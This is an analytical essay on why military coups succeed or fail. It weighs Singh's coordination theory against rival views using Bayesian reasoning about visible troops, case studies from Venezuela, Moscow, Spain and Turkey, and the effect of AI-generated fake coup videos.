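Orbach, a historian of the German and Japanese plots, thinks Singh's selection of cases is too narrow. It starts in 1950, so it leaves out the coups of interwar Europe (including Germany's Kapp Putsch of 1920), the coups in China between 1915 and 1937, the Japanese army revolt of February 1936 and the July 1944 plot against Hitler. Seven of the eight detailed cases come from Ghana, so the conclusions may apply less well to coups elsewhere.

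This criticism is only partly convincing when applied to the statistics. Singh tried to include every coup attempt in the period. According to Good Authority, he found at least one attempt in 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia. Success rates also vary little between these regions. In Albrecht and colleagues' data, they range from 46% in sub-Saharan Africa to 56% in Asia, with the Americas at 50%.

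The interviews are harder to generalize from. The officers Singh interviewed belonged to an army that went through seven coup attempts in fourteen years, and that experience may have taught them to base their decisions on guesses about what others would do. In an army without that experience, officers might instead follow their oath, their chain of command or their convictions, even if coups succeeded at a similar rate.

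Orbach uses two historical cases to test Singh's claim that ideology does not matter, and both begin much as Singh would expect. On the afternoon of 20 July 1944, when it was still unclear whether the bomb had killed Hitler, the plotters influenced many officers by assuring them that the whole army had joined the coup. But the plotters failed to take the radio stations. After the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on air that Hitler was alive, even earlier supporters began to desert. The plotters kept claiming universal support, but nobody believed them any more, because officers on both sides thought the troops would not turn against a living Hitler.

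In Tokyo in February 1936, lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers in a revolt. They assassinated political and military leaders and occupied much of the city centre. Then they hesitated, and became almost paralysed whenever they met senior officers. Their reaction also bears on the dispute over rank, because it suggests that a general could affect armed men in a way that had little to do with his own firepower.

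The army's leaders were divided at first, and in the early hours those who favoured the revolt were better placed. Some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down and told his generals he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if they did not act. After that, Orbach writes, nobody who mattered could support the rebels. The generals still took three days to end the revolt because they wanted to avoid a battle in central Tokyo.

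Orbach concludes that ideology and civilians can each be decisive. Singh has a good reply about civilians because, according to Orbach's own summary, Singh makes an exception for those with strong influence over officers. An emperor whom soldiers regard as divine clearly fits that exception.

The answer on ideology depends on how it influenced officers. An officer who obeyed the emperor because he believed him divine would have done so even if no one else had. Another may have cared little about divinity but known that everyone else would obey, and that they expected the same of him. For him, the emperor's order was an exceptionally strong public signal. Both kinds of officer abandoned the rebels, so the outcome does not show which was more common. Orbach's remark that even enthusiastic supporters of the revolt could not resist the order is consistent with both.

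These two cases are consistent with the claim that an officer's opinion of the plotters' cause is a poor guide to the side he will take, but they make Singh's broader claim that ideology does not matter hard to defend. Ideology can still determine which messages officers believe and whose word they expect one another to follow. A display that would convince one army may therefore fail in another.

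### Participation and success

The newest statistical evidence comes from Baker and colleagues, who fitted their global game to a register of coups kept by the Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois. Their data cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. At least one coup took place in 839 country-years (a country-year is one country in one year).

They inferred how many people had joined each coup from the register's descriptions, because it does not record the number. They treated coups labelled conspiratorial as "weak" attacks, in which fewer than 10% of potential participants joined, and coups labelled popular as "strong" ones, in which more than 90% joined. The last row of the table, which leaves out the weak attacks, is calculated from their figures.

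| Type of attack | Failed | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 254 | 305 | 54.6% |
| Strong | 11 | 71 | 86.6% |
| All | 463 | 376 | 44.8% |
| All except weak | 265 | 376 | 58.7% |

The zero successes among the 198 weak attacks in the table follow from the definition of a coup conspiracy. *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (Cline Center, 2022) defines a conspiracy as a planned coup that others thwarted before the plotters took any action. The register contained 188 of these at that time, close to the number of weak attacks in the table. A plot that never began cannot succeed, so the zero is not evidence that a narrow faction would fail if it launched a coup.

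The figure for strong attacks has a milder form of the same problem. *List of coups and coup attempts*, an unfinished Wikipedia draft by SamuelRiv, reproduces the codebook's definition of a popular revolt as "an irregular regime change". An event qualifies if, for example, a large rebellion overthrows the leader or forces a resignation. The definition therefore partly assumes success, although the 11 failures show that the coders did not apply it strictly. The label also refers to civilians in the streets, so a coup supported by the entire officer corps while the public stayed at home would be coded as "neither", as would a coup by a single battalion.

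This coding also affects what Baker and colleagues infer about the confusion that officers face. They measure this confusion by the typical size of the errors in people's private information. With country characteristics included, they estimate this at about 1.75 times the spread of regime strength. Under their model, someone with errors that large should give his private information only about a quarter of the weight and give the rest to what everybody already knows about governments of that kind. If that estimate is right, it strongly supports Singh's "fog of coup".

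But the estimate depends heavily on the "neither" category. In the model, accurate information makes participation nearly all-or-nothing, so middling participation indicates large errors. If ordinary military coups fall in the middle group only because the register has no label for their size, the estimate partly measures missing data. Leaving out the thwarted plots would raise the middle group from 67% to 87% of all cases and probably increase the estimate. Baker and colleagues found that the estimate changed when they moved the 10% and 90% cutoffs.

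This problem affects their other results less, because those depend mainly on when coups occurred and whether they succeeded. Coups were less common in countries that were richer, faster-growing or more democratic, or that had longer-lasting regimes, and more common where there had been more protests. Measures to protect governments from coups were associated with weaker regimes. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments adopt such measures because they already feel threatened, so the finding does not mean that the measures backfire.

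They also simulated a world in which people had more reliable information. The number of successful coups rose by only about 0.2%, while mistakes, such as large numbers of people joining a coup that then failed, fell by roughly half. However, the sample for this simulation contained only three such mistakes among 398 coups, too few to support any firm conclusion.

None of this tests the coordination theory against its rivals, because Baker and colleagues assume a coordination game and estimate its parameters. Even a perfect count of participants would not distinguish the three theories, because they all predict that coups with many participants usually succeed, whether because they have more guns, more officers prefer them or each new recruit persuades the next. The order of events would be better evidence. If expectations decide coups, undecided officers should join after the plotters appear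 to be winning, even where the plotters are outgunned and disliked.

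## What soldiers in the streets reveal

Undecided officers judge a coup partly by what they can see. Suppose an infantry company has parked its trucks across the road to the presidential palace before dawn. A colonel who drives past can draw several conclusions, some much more reliable than others.

He can be fairly sure that somebody ordered the company out and that its soldiers obeyed. Any of a hundred soldiers could have refused, slipped away or telephoned a loyal superior, and most of them evidently didn't. But their obedience doesn't prove that they support the coup. They may think they are on an exercise or protecting the president from somebody else's coup.

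The company also had to reach the palace. If its barracks are 30 kilometres away, it probably passed police posts and other garrisons without being stopped. Commanders along the route may support the plotters, but they may also have missed the trucks or been unwilling to fire on fellow soldiers, as many of Singh's interviewees in Ghana were. The colonel therefore learns only that these units, which he cannot see, have not resisted yet.

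An observer can learn the soldiers' branch, and perhaps their regiment, from badges and vehicle markings. A company of paratroopers is evidence of support among the paratroops, but very little evidence of support in the navy. A company of the presidential guard would be stronger evidence of broad support, because governments pick guards for their loyalty and a narrow faction would struggle to recruit them. If the most senior person in sight is a captain, the observer can't tell whether anyone of higher rank has joined the coup.

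The soldiers' conduct is evidence too. Singh told On the Media that strong plotters carry out quick, orderly and almost silent coups, while weaker ones use more force to compensate. On that view, gunfire around the palace should lower the colonel's estimate of the plotters' support, even if the plotters are winning the firefight.

Seeing troops in the streets may not tell observers which side the troops are on. In January 2026, China's government announced investigations into two of its most senior generals, including Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. Videos then spread that seemed to show military vehicles on the expressways into Beijing. SinoInsider's *Why military units haven’t yet issued loyalty pledges* (2026) listed a rumour that troops loyal to Zhang were marching on the capital, while Defense Mirror's *Troops Deployed in Beijing after Arrest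 of Officials Involved in Suspected Coup* (2026) described a convoy as the government's own deployment.

### Signals and indices

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished between signals and indices, which helps explain why troops can persuade where words do not. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* says that an actor can send signals of its intentions "on the cheap", whereas an index is hard to fake, either because faking it would demand too much of the actor or because it is so closely tied to what the actor fundamentally is. Jervis was writing about states in the nuclear age, but plotters also need to be believed by people who know they have reason to lie.

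Some scholars use "signal" more broadly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies it to any act in which a sender communicates information to influence a receiver. Under this definition, a column of tanks on the main avenue is a signal, since the plotters want officers to see it. It also contains an index, because officers believe it knowing that the plotters needed such things as a commander, willing crews and a clear road to produce it.

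Evidence of military support is persuasive if a narrow faction would find it harder to produce than a widely supported group would. The announcement "the whole army is with us" fails this test because both groups can make it equally easily. An index need not be expensive. A lavish television studio would prove nothing about military support, because a narrow faction with a rich backer could pay for it as easily as a united army could.

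### How much five units prove

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here the hypotheses are that the plotters have broad military backing and that they are a narrow faction.

Suppose an officer initially puts the chance of broad backing at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and any given unit is three times as likely to appear in the streets if backing is broad as if it is not. If the units decide independently, then by Bayes's rule each new unit the officer sees multiplies the odds by three. The first moves the odds to 3 to 4, and the second to 9 to 4.

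| Independent units seen | Odds of broad backing | Chance of broad backing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| 4 | 81 to 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 243 to 4 | 98% |

An officer who needs a 75% chance of success to join a coup, and who assumes that a coup succeeds if and only if it has broad backing, would stay out after seeing two units but join after seeing three.

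Now suppose that all five units obey one commander. Once the officer has seen the first unit, the other four add no evidence, because the same order would have brought them all out. Together the five raise the chance only to 43%, as one unit would. The officer sees the same number of soldiers in both cases.

Real units fall between these cases. Battalions in one brigade share a commander but have colonels who can stall, and brigades from different services may have leaders who trained together and phoned each other the night before. The officer usually doesn't know how closely the units are linked, and this doubt weakens the plotters' signal more than one might expect. Suppose an independent unit has a 60% chance of appearing if backing is broad and a 20% chance if it is narrow, and a single commander of all five units would bring them out with the same probabilities. Five independent units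 would all appear for a narrow faction only about 3 times in 10,000, while a single commander would bring out all five 2,000 times in 10,000. So if the faction is narrow and five units have appeared, they almost certainly share a commander.

If an officer at first thinks the units are equally likely to have one commander or five, he should therefore end up at about 46%, barely above the figure for a single unit. Even if he starts out 99% sure that the units are independent, he should reach only 90%, not 98%. Learning that two of the units belong to rival services would help him more than seeing several more trucks.

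Units that stay away are also evidence. With the same figures, a unit fails to appear 40% of the time if backing is broad and 80% of the time if it is narrow, so each absence halves the odds of broad backing. An officer who watches for ten independent units and sees five should put the chance of broad backing at about 65%. Someone who sees those five on television and doesn't think about the rest would put it at 98%.

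The ratio of three is invented, and officers do not calculate odds this way during a coup. The ratio also depends on soldiers being able to refuse to come, so it cannot be assumed to hold for robots.

### Guaidó's video

On 30 April 2019, Venezuela's opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, appeared with soldiers in a video appealing to military officers, but persuaded very few of them. More than 50 countries already recognised him as interim president. *In Venezuela, Waiting for Guaidó* (Sabatini, 2019) recounts that in the video, which appeared that morning, he called on supporters to fill the streets and on officers to turn against President Nicolás Maduro. Men in helmets and green fatigues stood behind him, with armoured vehicles in the background.

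Singh told Foreign Policy that the soldiers in the picture were too junior and that their presence "doesn't carry very much weight" (excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups*). He said Guaidó would have needed a high-ranking officer at his side to be more credible. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed*, Singh also said that a viewer of the video could not tell who was supporting Guaidó, and that generals would have had a very different effect.

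The calculation above supports Singh's reading. A general's presence is evidence about every unit that might take his orders. The Nation put Guaidó's military support at no more than a few dozen soldiers, and even a few hundred of the same rank would hardly have helped him if they had all followed the same captain.

The most informative person in the video may have been a civilian, Guaidó's mentor Leopoldo López, who had been under house arrest. According to GZERO Media's *Venezuela*, his appearance suggested that the soldiers guarding him had changed sides. His freedom was an index, since he could hardly have been there unless someone in the security services had let him go. Axios' *The day Maduro almost fell* (2021) reports that the head of the secret police, Christopher Figuera, helped him escape. A viewer who inferred a defection was therefore right, but it would have been a mistake to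 count López's freedom and Figuera's defection as separate signs of support.

Guaidó's side had expected much more. According to Axios's reconstruction of the plan, the head of the supreme court, Maikel Moreno, would declare Maduro illegitimate, and the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino, would then publicly align the armed forces with the court. A go-between said that the opposition had spoken to everyone in the inner circle and that nobody had refused. Such private assurances are easy to give. Neither man made his declaration, and the next morning Padrino was smiling beside Maduro on state television.

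People who knew the plan learned a lot when the promised declarations did not come. Francisco Santos, Colombia's ambassador in Washington, had been coordinating with Guaidó's team and began to think the attempt was failing when nothing had happened after four or five hours. An army captain in the provinces who knew nothing of any promised declaration could still notice that the defence minister had not appeared with Guaidó.

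The evidence doesn't settle whether a better video would have changed the outcome. Guaidó stood among junior soldiers largely because no general had publicly committed himself, so the video was unimpressive but accurate. But the go-between told Axios that the military was only ever going to side with the winning team. If so, several senior men may have been waiting for one another, and the sight of one beside Guaidó might have persuaded the rest to join. Even people close to the effort don't know whether the insiders double-crossed them, hedged their bets or lost their nerve.

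### Named commanders and simultaneous broadcasts

A general who appears in public to support a coup reveals that he thinks its chance of success is above the minimum he needs to join. If he would lose three times as much from failure as he would gain from success, his appearance implies that he thinks the chance is above 75%. Officers elsewhere may not know why he thinks so, but they can reasonably assume that a general has better information than they do.

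This inference is weaker if the general has little to lose. Suppose he expected the government to arrest him next week anyway, so that his possible gain is three times his possible loss. His appearance then shows only that he puts the coup's chance of success above 25%. A sensible officer would consider what the general faced without a coup, as well as his rank. He would also allow for vanity and bad judgement, which are not rare among people who launch coups.

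Officers can also check a statement that names a general. They know which units answer to him, some have served under him, and they can call his headquarters to ask whether the troops are moving. When a statement is unsigned, like the one the Turkish plotters had a newsreader deliver in 2016, officers don't know which general to ask about.

The plotters' wording also indicates how much support they have. Singh in effect advises onlookers to notice whether plotters are still asking for help. The Kellogg Institute quotes him contrasting "We can win if only we have your support" with "We've already won". Guaidó called on military leaders to join him, which drew attention to the fact that they hadn't. Officers know that plotters can easily claim victory without having won, but a plea for support is more believable because it makes the person making it look weak.

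Guaidó also announced his move on Twitter. Singh asked GZERO Media who would be reading Twitter at five in the morning, and said that even a viral tweet reaches about 2% of the population over five days, while coups are over in hours. He added that a Venezuelan commander would not want state intelligence to see that he followed Guaidó. An officer who read the message therefore had good reason to think that most of his colleagues had not, and that any who had would keep quiet about it.

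A simultaneous national broadcast removes much of that doubt by creating common knowledge among commanders. It is also an index, because a speaker can get onto the national channel only with the cooperation of the people who run and guard the station, or with enough force to do without it, whereas anyone with a phone can post a clip. The soldiers outside a broadcasting station and the general speaking inside it therefore corroborate each other, but they add less than two independent pieces of evidence would, because he may have sent the soldiers.

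Presidents also need to be seen. Singh told GZERO Media that Maduro should have gone on television immediately, and that waiting 12 hours made him look weak.

### Officers, the government and civilians

People watching a coup differ in what they want to find out and what they already know. A general at Guaidó's side would have reassured officers, but Singh noted that Guaidó also had to present his move as civilian and constitutional. A row of generals could have made it look like a military takeover to everyone else.

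Officers mainly want to know what other officers will do. They are the best equipped to judge, since they recognise units and know which commanders dislike each other. They treat the soldiers in the street as a sample of the whole force.

The government knows which troops it sent out, so it can identify a strange column at once, but it doesn't know who will obey its next order. It may therefore ask for public pledges of loyalty. PressOne.PH's *PH military did not withdraw support from Marcos Jr.’s administration* recounts that the armed forces of the Philippines gave such a pledge on 18 September 2025, reaffirming their loyalty to the constitution while some groups were urging them to abandon the government. A pledge is easy to give, and secret plotters would give one too, so it proves little. A refusal is far more informative. An unconfirmed rumour about China in January 2026 was that Xi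 Jinping had demanded such statements and most commanders had stayed silent. The rumour shows how people read silence from officers.

A government's reaction can change its officers' loyalties. The go-between in the Axios account thought the military might have turned on Maduro if he had dismissed the chiefs who had plotted behind his back. Instead, Maduro assured them of his loyalty, and they took their places beside him one by one.

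Civilians can rarely tell one regiment from another, and many are trying to decide whether it is safe to go out. Carlos Sandoval, a literature professor in Caracas, told Axios that he had seen on social media that Guaidó and López were together at the La Carlota air base. When he went outside, he saw a national guard officer shooting at people gathered in the street. Then an armed pro-government group opened fire right outside a police station. Sandoval reasoned that the police would not have been so unsure what to do if the security forces had really been changing sides. He was right, but he had to risk being shot to find out. Four protesters died that day and more than 200 were injured.

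Foreign audiences had even less information. They saw a striking picture of a politician among soldiers but, unlike people at the La Carlota base, could not see who held the gate. The Nation complained that international outlets kept reporting a widespread military uprising after the fighting outside the base had made it clear that Guaidó did not hold it.

### Faked coups on screen

Generative AI lets almost anybody make such a picture. On 9 December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted a video on TikTok, and soon afterwards on Facebook, in which a fictitious reporter announced a coup in France. He explained in Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025) that he had learned to make AI videos from a course on YouTube. He hoped to earn money from advertising, and the video made him seven euros.

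The reporter in the fake report appeared on Live 24, a channel that does not exist, and attributed the takeover to an unnamed colonel. Behind her were the Eiffel Tower and flashing police lights. This was poor evidence by the standards of a real coup, since it included no named commander or identifiable regiment. It still drew more than 12 million views according to Euronews' *Paris taken by a coup* (2025), and more than 16 million according to Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French ‘coup’*.

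The number of views does not show how many people believed the video. The only prominent person known to have taken it seriously is an African head of state, whom President Emmanuel Macron did not name. The leader wrote to Macron on Sunday 14 December to ask what was happening and said he was very worried, according to Heise's *Fake news about coup*. Writing to Macron was a good way to check, since a deposed president would probably not have been free to answer. No account records how long the leader had believed the story.

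Removing the video took longer. Facebook refused to take it down, saying it did not break the platform's rules. *France's Macron Upset With Facebook* (Abo Marq, 2025) reports that three days after Macron learned of the video, it was still online with a small label warning that it might be digitally altered. The boy deleted it himself a few hours later, soon after a call from the newspaper Le Monde. It had been up for about eight days. An earlier fake from the same account, made to look like a report by the French broadcaster RFI, had drawn more than 3 million views before its removal.

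The rumours about China in January 2026 fooled, or at least tempted, more professional audiences. The government announced the investigations of the two generals on 24 January. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2026) records that by the morning of 26 January, users of X had written a correction saying there were no verified reports of a shooting or a coup attempt. That day, IntelliNews' *Questions mount as China scrambles to quash coup rumours* (2026) concluded that the facts pointed to a purge by Xi. Yet a day later, The Spectator's *Has Xi Jinping fought off another coup?* (2026) retold "unconfirmed reports" of a deadly gunfight at a Beijing hotel between Zhang's troops and Xi's guards. In February, Fair Observer's *Xi Jinping’s China* (2026) called the episode a coup that never was, and said that fringe outlets had shown AI-doctored videos of tanks supposedly in Beijing's suburbs.

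Rumours of this kind can spread without AI. Truthdig's *Chinese Coup Rumors Run to Ground* describes an earlier scare over military vehicles in Beijing, after which the authorities arrested six people and closed 16 websites. AI has made the supporting evidence easier to produce, especially the named commander.

Several fakes in 2026 used a general's face or name. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Nigerian Military Leadership* (2026) records that Nigeria's Defence Headquarters disowned a video of its two most senior officers in June. In July, a fake speech had India's Chief of Defence Staff claiming that more than 30,000 soldiers had resigned over the treatment of student protesters. According to IANS's *Jantar Mantar protests* (2026), India's government fact-checkers declared the speech fake and blamed Pakistani propaganda accounts.

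The same month, a forged screenshot showed Uganda's army chief, Muhoozi Kainerugaba, announcing on X that he had overthrown his father, President Yoweri Museveni. The general is known for controversial posts, which made the forgery a little more plausible. The fact-checking organisation Africa Check reported in an article carried by allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) that it found no such post on his verified account. It also noticed that someone had cropped the account's handle out of the screenshot, and it found no reports of a coup in credible media.

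These accounts describe how the fakes were shared and denied, but most do not establish how many people believed them or for how long. None describes an officer changing sides because of a fake. That is only some reassurance, because the fakes appeared when no coup was under way. Officers could check by calling a colleague or looking out of the window, and they did not have to choose a side.

During a real coup, some of the checks that worked here would be weaker. Africa Check could reason that a coup in Uganda would be major international news, but in the first hours of a takeover, with stations off the air, an absence of reports proves much less. A government would also issue a denial whether or not the rumour was true. Africanews' *Central African Republic army denies coup rumours* (2026) describes a rare public statement in June 2026 in which the army denied that a coup was being plotted.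 Readers had to decide how much to trust the army. After another fake in August, Nigeria's Defence Headquarters listed its official accounts on Facebook, X and other platforms, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *DHQ raises alarm over AI video linking CDS to politics* (2026). Such a list exposes impostors who use other accounts, but a post on an official account shows only that whoever controls the account sent it.

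Convincing fakes change the earlier calculation a lot. The starting chance of broad backing is still 20%, and each unit comes out 60% of the time if backing is broad and 20% if it is narrow. If there is also a 50% chance that a unit that stayed in barracks is shown in the street by a convincing fake, a video of the unit turns up 80% of the time if backing is broad and 60% if it is narrow. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 3 to 1.33. Five such videos raise the chance of broad backing to about 51%, compared with 98% for five independent units seen in person. If one forger made all the fakes, the figure is only about 21%, because the videos are not independent evidence, just as five units under one commander count once.

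An officer who cannot tell genuine footage from fakes has to discount both. This hurts plotters who really do have the army's support, and also a president who has escaped capture and has only a phone camera to prove it.

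## When troops in the streets convinced and when they did not

The Soviet plotters of August 1991 had almost everything that Guaidó lacked. They included the vice president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Early on 19 August they announced that President Mikhail Gorbachev was ill and that an emergency committee had taken over. Tanks from two divisions drove into Moscow, and paratroopers surrounded the television centre. The coup still collapsed within three days. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* reports Singh's calculation that almost 70% of coups led from the top of the armed forces succeed.

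### Moscow, August 1991

An officer who saw the tanks and concluded that the high command backed the coup was partly right. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) finds no evidence that any general refused the tasks assigned by the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov. Senior officers also seem to have raised no objections on 20 August, when they met to plan an attack on the White House, the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was leading the resistance.

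But the commanders who were willing to send troops into the city would not use them against civilians, and people on the street could not tell this by looking at the soldiers. The airborne commander, Pavel Grachev, later testified that he thought the attack a "dubious idea" but kept his opinion to himself. He and the head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, were privately promising Yeltsin that they would defy an order to attack. Each man at the planning meeting therefore saw only generals who appeared to agree.

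Grachev's paratroopers were just as ambiguous a signal, because both sides could count them as their own. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011), an opinion column, recounts that he sent a battalion to the White House, let the plotters believe it had taken control of the building and told Yeltsin it had come to protect him. Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup* says armoured vehicles there had in effect become part of the barricades.

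Accounts differ on whether anyone openly refused an order. According to the Moscow Times column, Grachev and his deputies rejected an order on the evening of 19 August to arrest Yeltsin. Time repeated a story that Grachev and Shaposhnikov had flatly refused to attack the White House. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* describes officers publicly complying while privately hedging, and it quotes Boris Gromov, a general at the planning meeting, as saying that not one participant refused his task. This last account is more believable, because officers had good reason to say they had resisted the coup once it had failed.

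Television exposed the plotters' weakness. At their press conference on 19 August, Vice President Gennady Yanayev's hands visibly shook. Bonnell and Freidin's *Televorot* (1993) suggests that the plotters may not have known they were on live television. When a reporter asked Yanayev whether the public would see the whole event, he said it was not up to him. Trembling hands are an index in Jervis's sense, because fear makes them hard to control and a confident man has no reason to fake them.

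That evening the main news programme, "Vremia", showed Yeltsin standing on a tank and people building barricades. The programme usually drew about 150 million viewers, so any officer who saw the report could assume that most of his colleagues had seen it or would soon hear of it. The plotters had surrounded the station with paratroopers but had not got the people who made the programmes to cooperate. A columnist in The Moscow Times (2011) recalled another broadcast, in which a young newsreader took advantage of lax supervision to report everything the resisters had been doing.

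Officers adjusted their behaviour to the coup's chances of success. In a paper on the resistance, Martin reports that many waited to see who would win and that General Mikhail Moiseyev disappeared from view, so nobody could say he had supported or opposed the coup. The commander in Leningrad announced the state of emergency on local television, then declared himself neutral in the early hours of 21 August, once the coup was clearly failing.

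According to Orbach, Singh argues that the coup failed because Yeltsin's side misled the public and the army into believing that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. In fact, only a few troops went over to Yeltsin. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* gives the crowds more credit. Yazov stopped the attack after hearing how many people surrounded the White House, because he feared heavy bloodshed and perhaps civil war. Martin goes further, saying that citizens defeated the coup and that the plotters looked inept only because so many people declined to cooperate with them.

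The idea of a coup as a battle fits the Soviet August coup worst, because the plotters had far more force and did not use it. The idea of a coup as an election fits only slightly better. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later* reports that about 50,000 Muscovites gathered at the White House while most Russians did nothing, and quotes a former Defence Ministry spokesman saying that the army hated Yeltsin. Even officers who disliked Yeltsin would not shoot their way through a crowd for a committee that might fall within days.

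The coordination game remains as the explanation, but the crowd played a larger part in it than Singh suggests. The crowd could not have beaten a tank division, but it prevented the plotters from winning just by displaying troops. They now had to order the troops to shoot, and each commander had reason to think the others would not carry out that order.

The main rival explanation is incompetence. Foye (1991), in *A Lesson in Ineptitude*, written days after the coup collapsed, blamed mediocre leaders and a lack of popular support. The plotters had a list of 50 people to arrest, with Yeltsin at the top, but they caught none of them, according to Sebestyen (2026) in *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union*. This explanation partly overlaps with Singh's, because arresting Yeltsin would have removed the main person telling officers that the coup was failing.

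Professional observers also disagreed about what the tanks meant. According to Martin, the CIA advised President George Bush that the coup would probably succeed. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2011) show that the British ambassador was sceptical from the start.

### Spain, February 1981

In Spain's 1981 coup attempt, very few troops came out, and both sides understood how much that mattered. On the evening of 23 February, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and 200 armed Civil Guards stormed the lower house of parliament and took its members hostage. According to *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026), King Juan Carlos learned of it from the radio, where he was listening to the vote that Tejero interrupted. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch rebelled with 2,000 men and fifty tanks (The Olive Press,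 2026).

Muñoz Bolaños argues in *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F* that the plotters also needed Spain's eleven captains general, who each commanded the troops of one region, to make the public and the captive deputies feel that the army was in charge. A third plotter, General Alfonso Armada, would then offer to lead a government of national unity. The king and the joint chiefs of staff decided to keep units off the streets by every possible means, because soldiers there would symbolise a successful coup.

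The general commanding the Madrid region, Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, spent the evening telephoning his colleagues and wrote down where each one stood. His list is about as close as a historian can get to seeing undecided officers play a coordination game. He described three of the eleven, including himself, as loyal without conditions. One, Milans, had rebelled. Four depended on others:

- The general in Seville was waiting for the rest before he joined.
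- The general in Barcelona was loyal at heart but would join if Zaragoza did.
- The general in La Coruña would join if Burgos did.
- The general in the Balearic Islands was waiting to see what happened and would side with Milans.

The other three had doubts or thought that "something would have to be done". One of them, Antonio Elícegui in Zaragoza, kept calling Quintana Lacaci in Madrid to find out what he was going to do, while the command in Barcelona was watching Elícegui.

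Shortly after nine that evening, troops of an armoured division on exercise near Zaragoza left their quarters, but they were back by about half past nine. Muñoz Bolaños suggests that they may have returned because no captain general outside Valencia had sent his troops out, or because Armada's bid to lead a government had just resumed. If they had driven into the city and stayed, Barcelona might have followed, and then perhaps Seville. Elícegui told Armada that he was doing nothing himself but thought it a dirty trick to leave Milans alone.

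ABC's *Mensaje del Rey a los españoles* (1981) recorded that the king appeared on television at 1:14 in the morning in the uniform of a captain general of the army. Singh told On the Media that this broadcast defeated the coup, but that looks too simple given the timing. The armoured troops near Zaragoza had gone back more than three hours earlier, and about when the king spoke, Tejero was refusing to let Armada address the deputies. Armada had shown him a list of proposed ministers. Nobody had told Tejero about that part of the plan, and he called it a botched job.

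The king's broadcast repeated an order he had already sent the captains general, at 10:35 pm according to an unsigned file that Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* describes. For more than two and a half hours, each general had the order but could wonder how the others had taken it. After the broadcast, they all knew that everyone else had heard it, including the colonels who would have had to lead the tanks out. All three plotters had claimed to speak for the king, and this was their best argument until the broadcast contradicted it. By half past four, Milans had withdrawn his troops.

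The king has said that half of the captains general favoured joining the coup but would not go against him. Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026) notes that the 153 files Spain released in February 2026 contain no transcripts of those calls, so nobody can check his claim. Quintana Lacaci's list supports the claim that many wavered, but it records what generals told a colleague known to be loyal, and some may have sounded more loyal than they were.

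The coordination theory explains Spain better than either alternative. There was hardly any fighting, and if generals had simply backed the side they preferred, several more regions would probably have risen. The main doubt is that some officers may have obeyed the king out of personal loyalty, whatever they expected their colleagues to do. Orbach raised the same doubt about the 1936 coup attempt in Japan.

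### Turkey, July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, Turks saw tanks on the Bosphorus Bridge in Istanbul and aircraft attacking targets in Ankara. The force looked large, but it came from a small part of the armed forces. Cagaptay and Jeffrey, of the Washington Institute, say the plotters had significant backing only in the air force and the gendarmerie, and no real support in the army, which made up 65% of the armed forces. The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed* reports that the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, refused to join and that the plotters held him hostage.

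The plotters' opponents spoke first. At around 11 pm, according to Al-Monitor (2016), television networks were already telling viewers that a small group of renegades had launched a coup. The plotters' statement aired on the state channel only after midnight. It was anonymous, read out by a newsreader, and did nothing to rebut the claim that they were a narrow faction.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then reached the private channel CNN Türk by video call, and a presenter held the phone up to the camera. Defence-in-Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016) points out that the call proved he was alive, free and still in the country. Although the picture was poor, the call was good evidence that he was free, since a prisoner could hardly have called his supporters into the streets.

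Another broadcast may have mattered more to officers. Cagaptay and Jeffrey say the plot began to unravel when the commander of the Istanbul-based First Army spoke against it on television. The tanks on the bridge were in his area, so once he had disowned them, any officer could infer that they had come out without the orders they would normally need, and that seeing more of them would not be evidence of wider support.

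Crowds surrounded tanks and entered television studios. BOOM describes how people stormed the state broadcaster, and how the newsreader who had read the plotters' statement a few hours earlier then announced that civilians were back in control. Soldiers took over CNN Türk just after 3:30 am. Half an hour later a crowd broke in while the cameras were still running, so viewers could watch the plotters lose control of the building live.

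In Orbach's view, the Turkish plotters did just what Singh would have recommended, since they seized a major station and told the nation they had won. They failed because Erdoğan could still speak, angry crowds resisted and all the major opposition parties denounced them. Orbach argues that plotters in a modern country can hardly silence every channel, so one broadcast can no longer make a coup look finished. Because each side must expect its rival to be heard, it has to win allies in the media early and make the rival's news look fake. He concludes that coups resemble election campaigns more than Singh admits, and that Singh should reconsider his view that demonstrations don't matter.

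Singh can fairly reply that the Turkish plotters followed only half of his advice. He told On the Media that plotters have to shut down the stations they are not using, but these plotters closed CNN Türk only after it had carried Erdoğan's call. No general spoke for them, and RUSI's *A Coup to End Coups in Turkey?* says that they had no communications strategy. Still, a better-organised group might have closed every television station in Turkey without reaching every phone, so Orbach is right that plotters cannot monopolise information.

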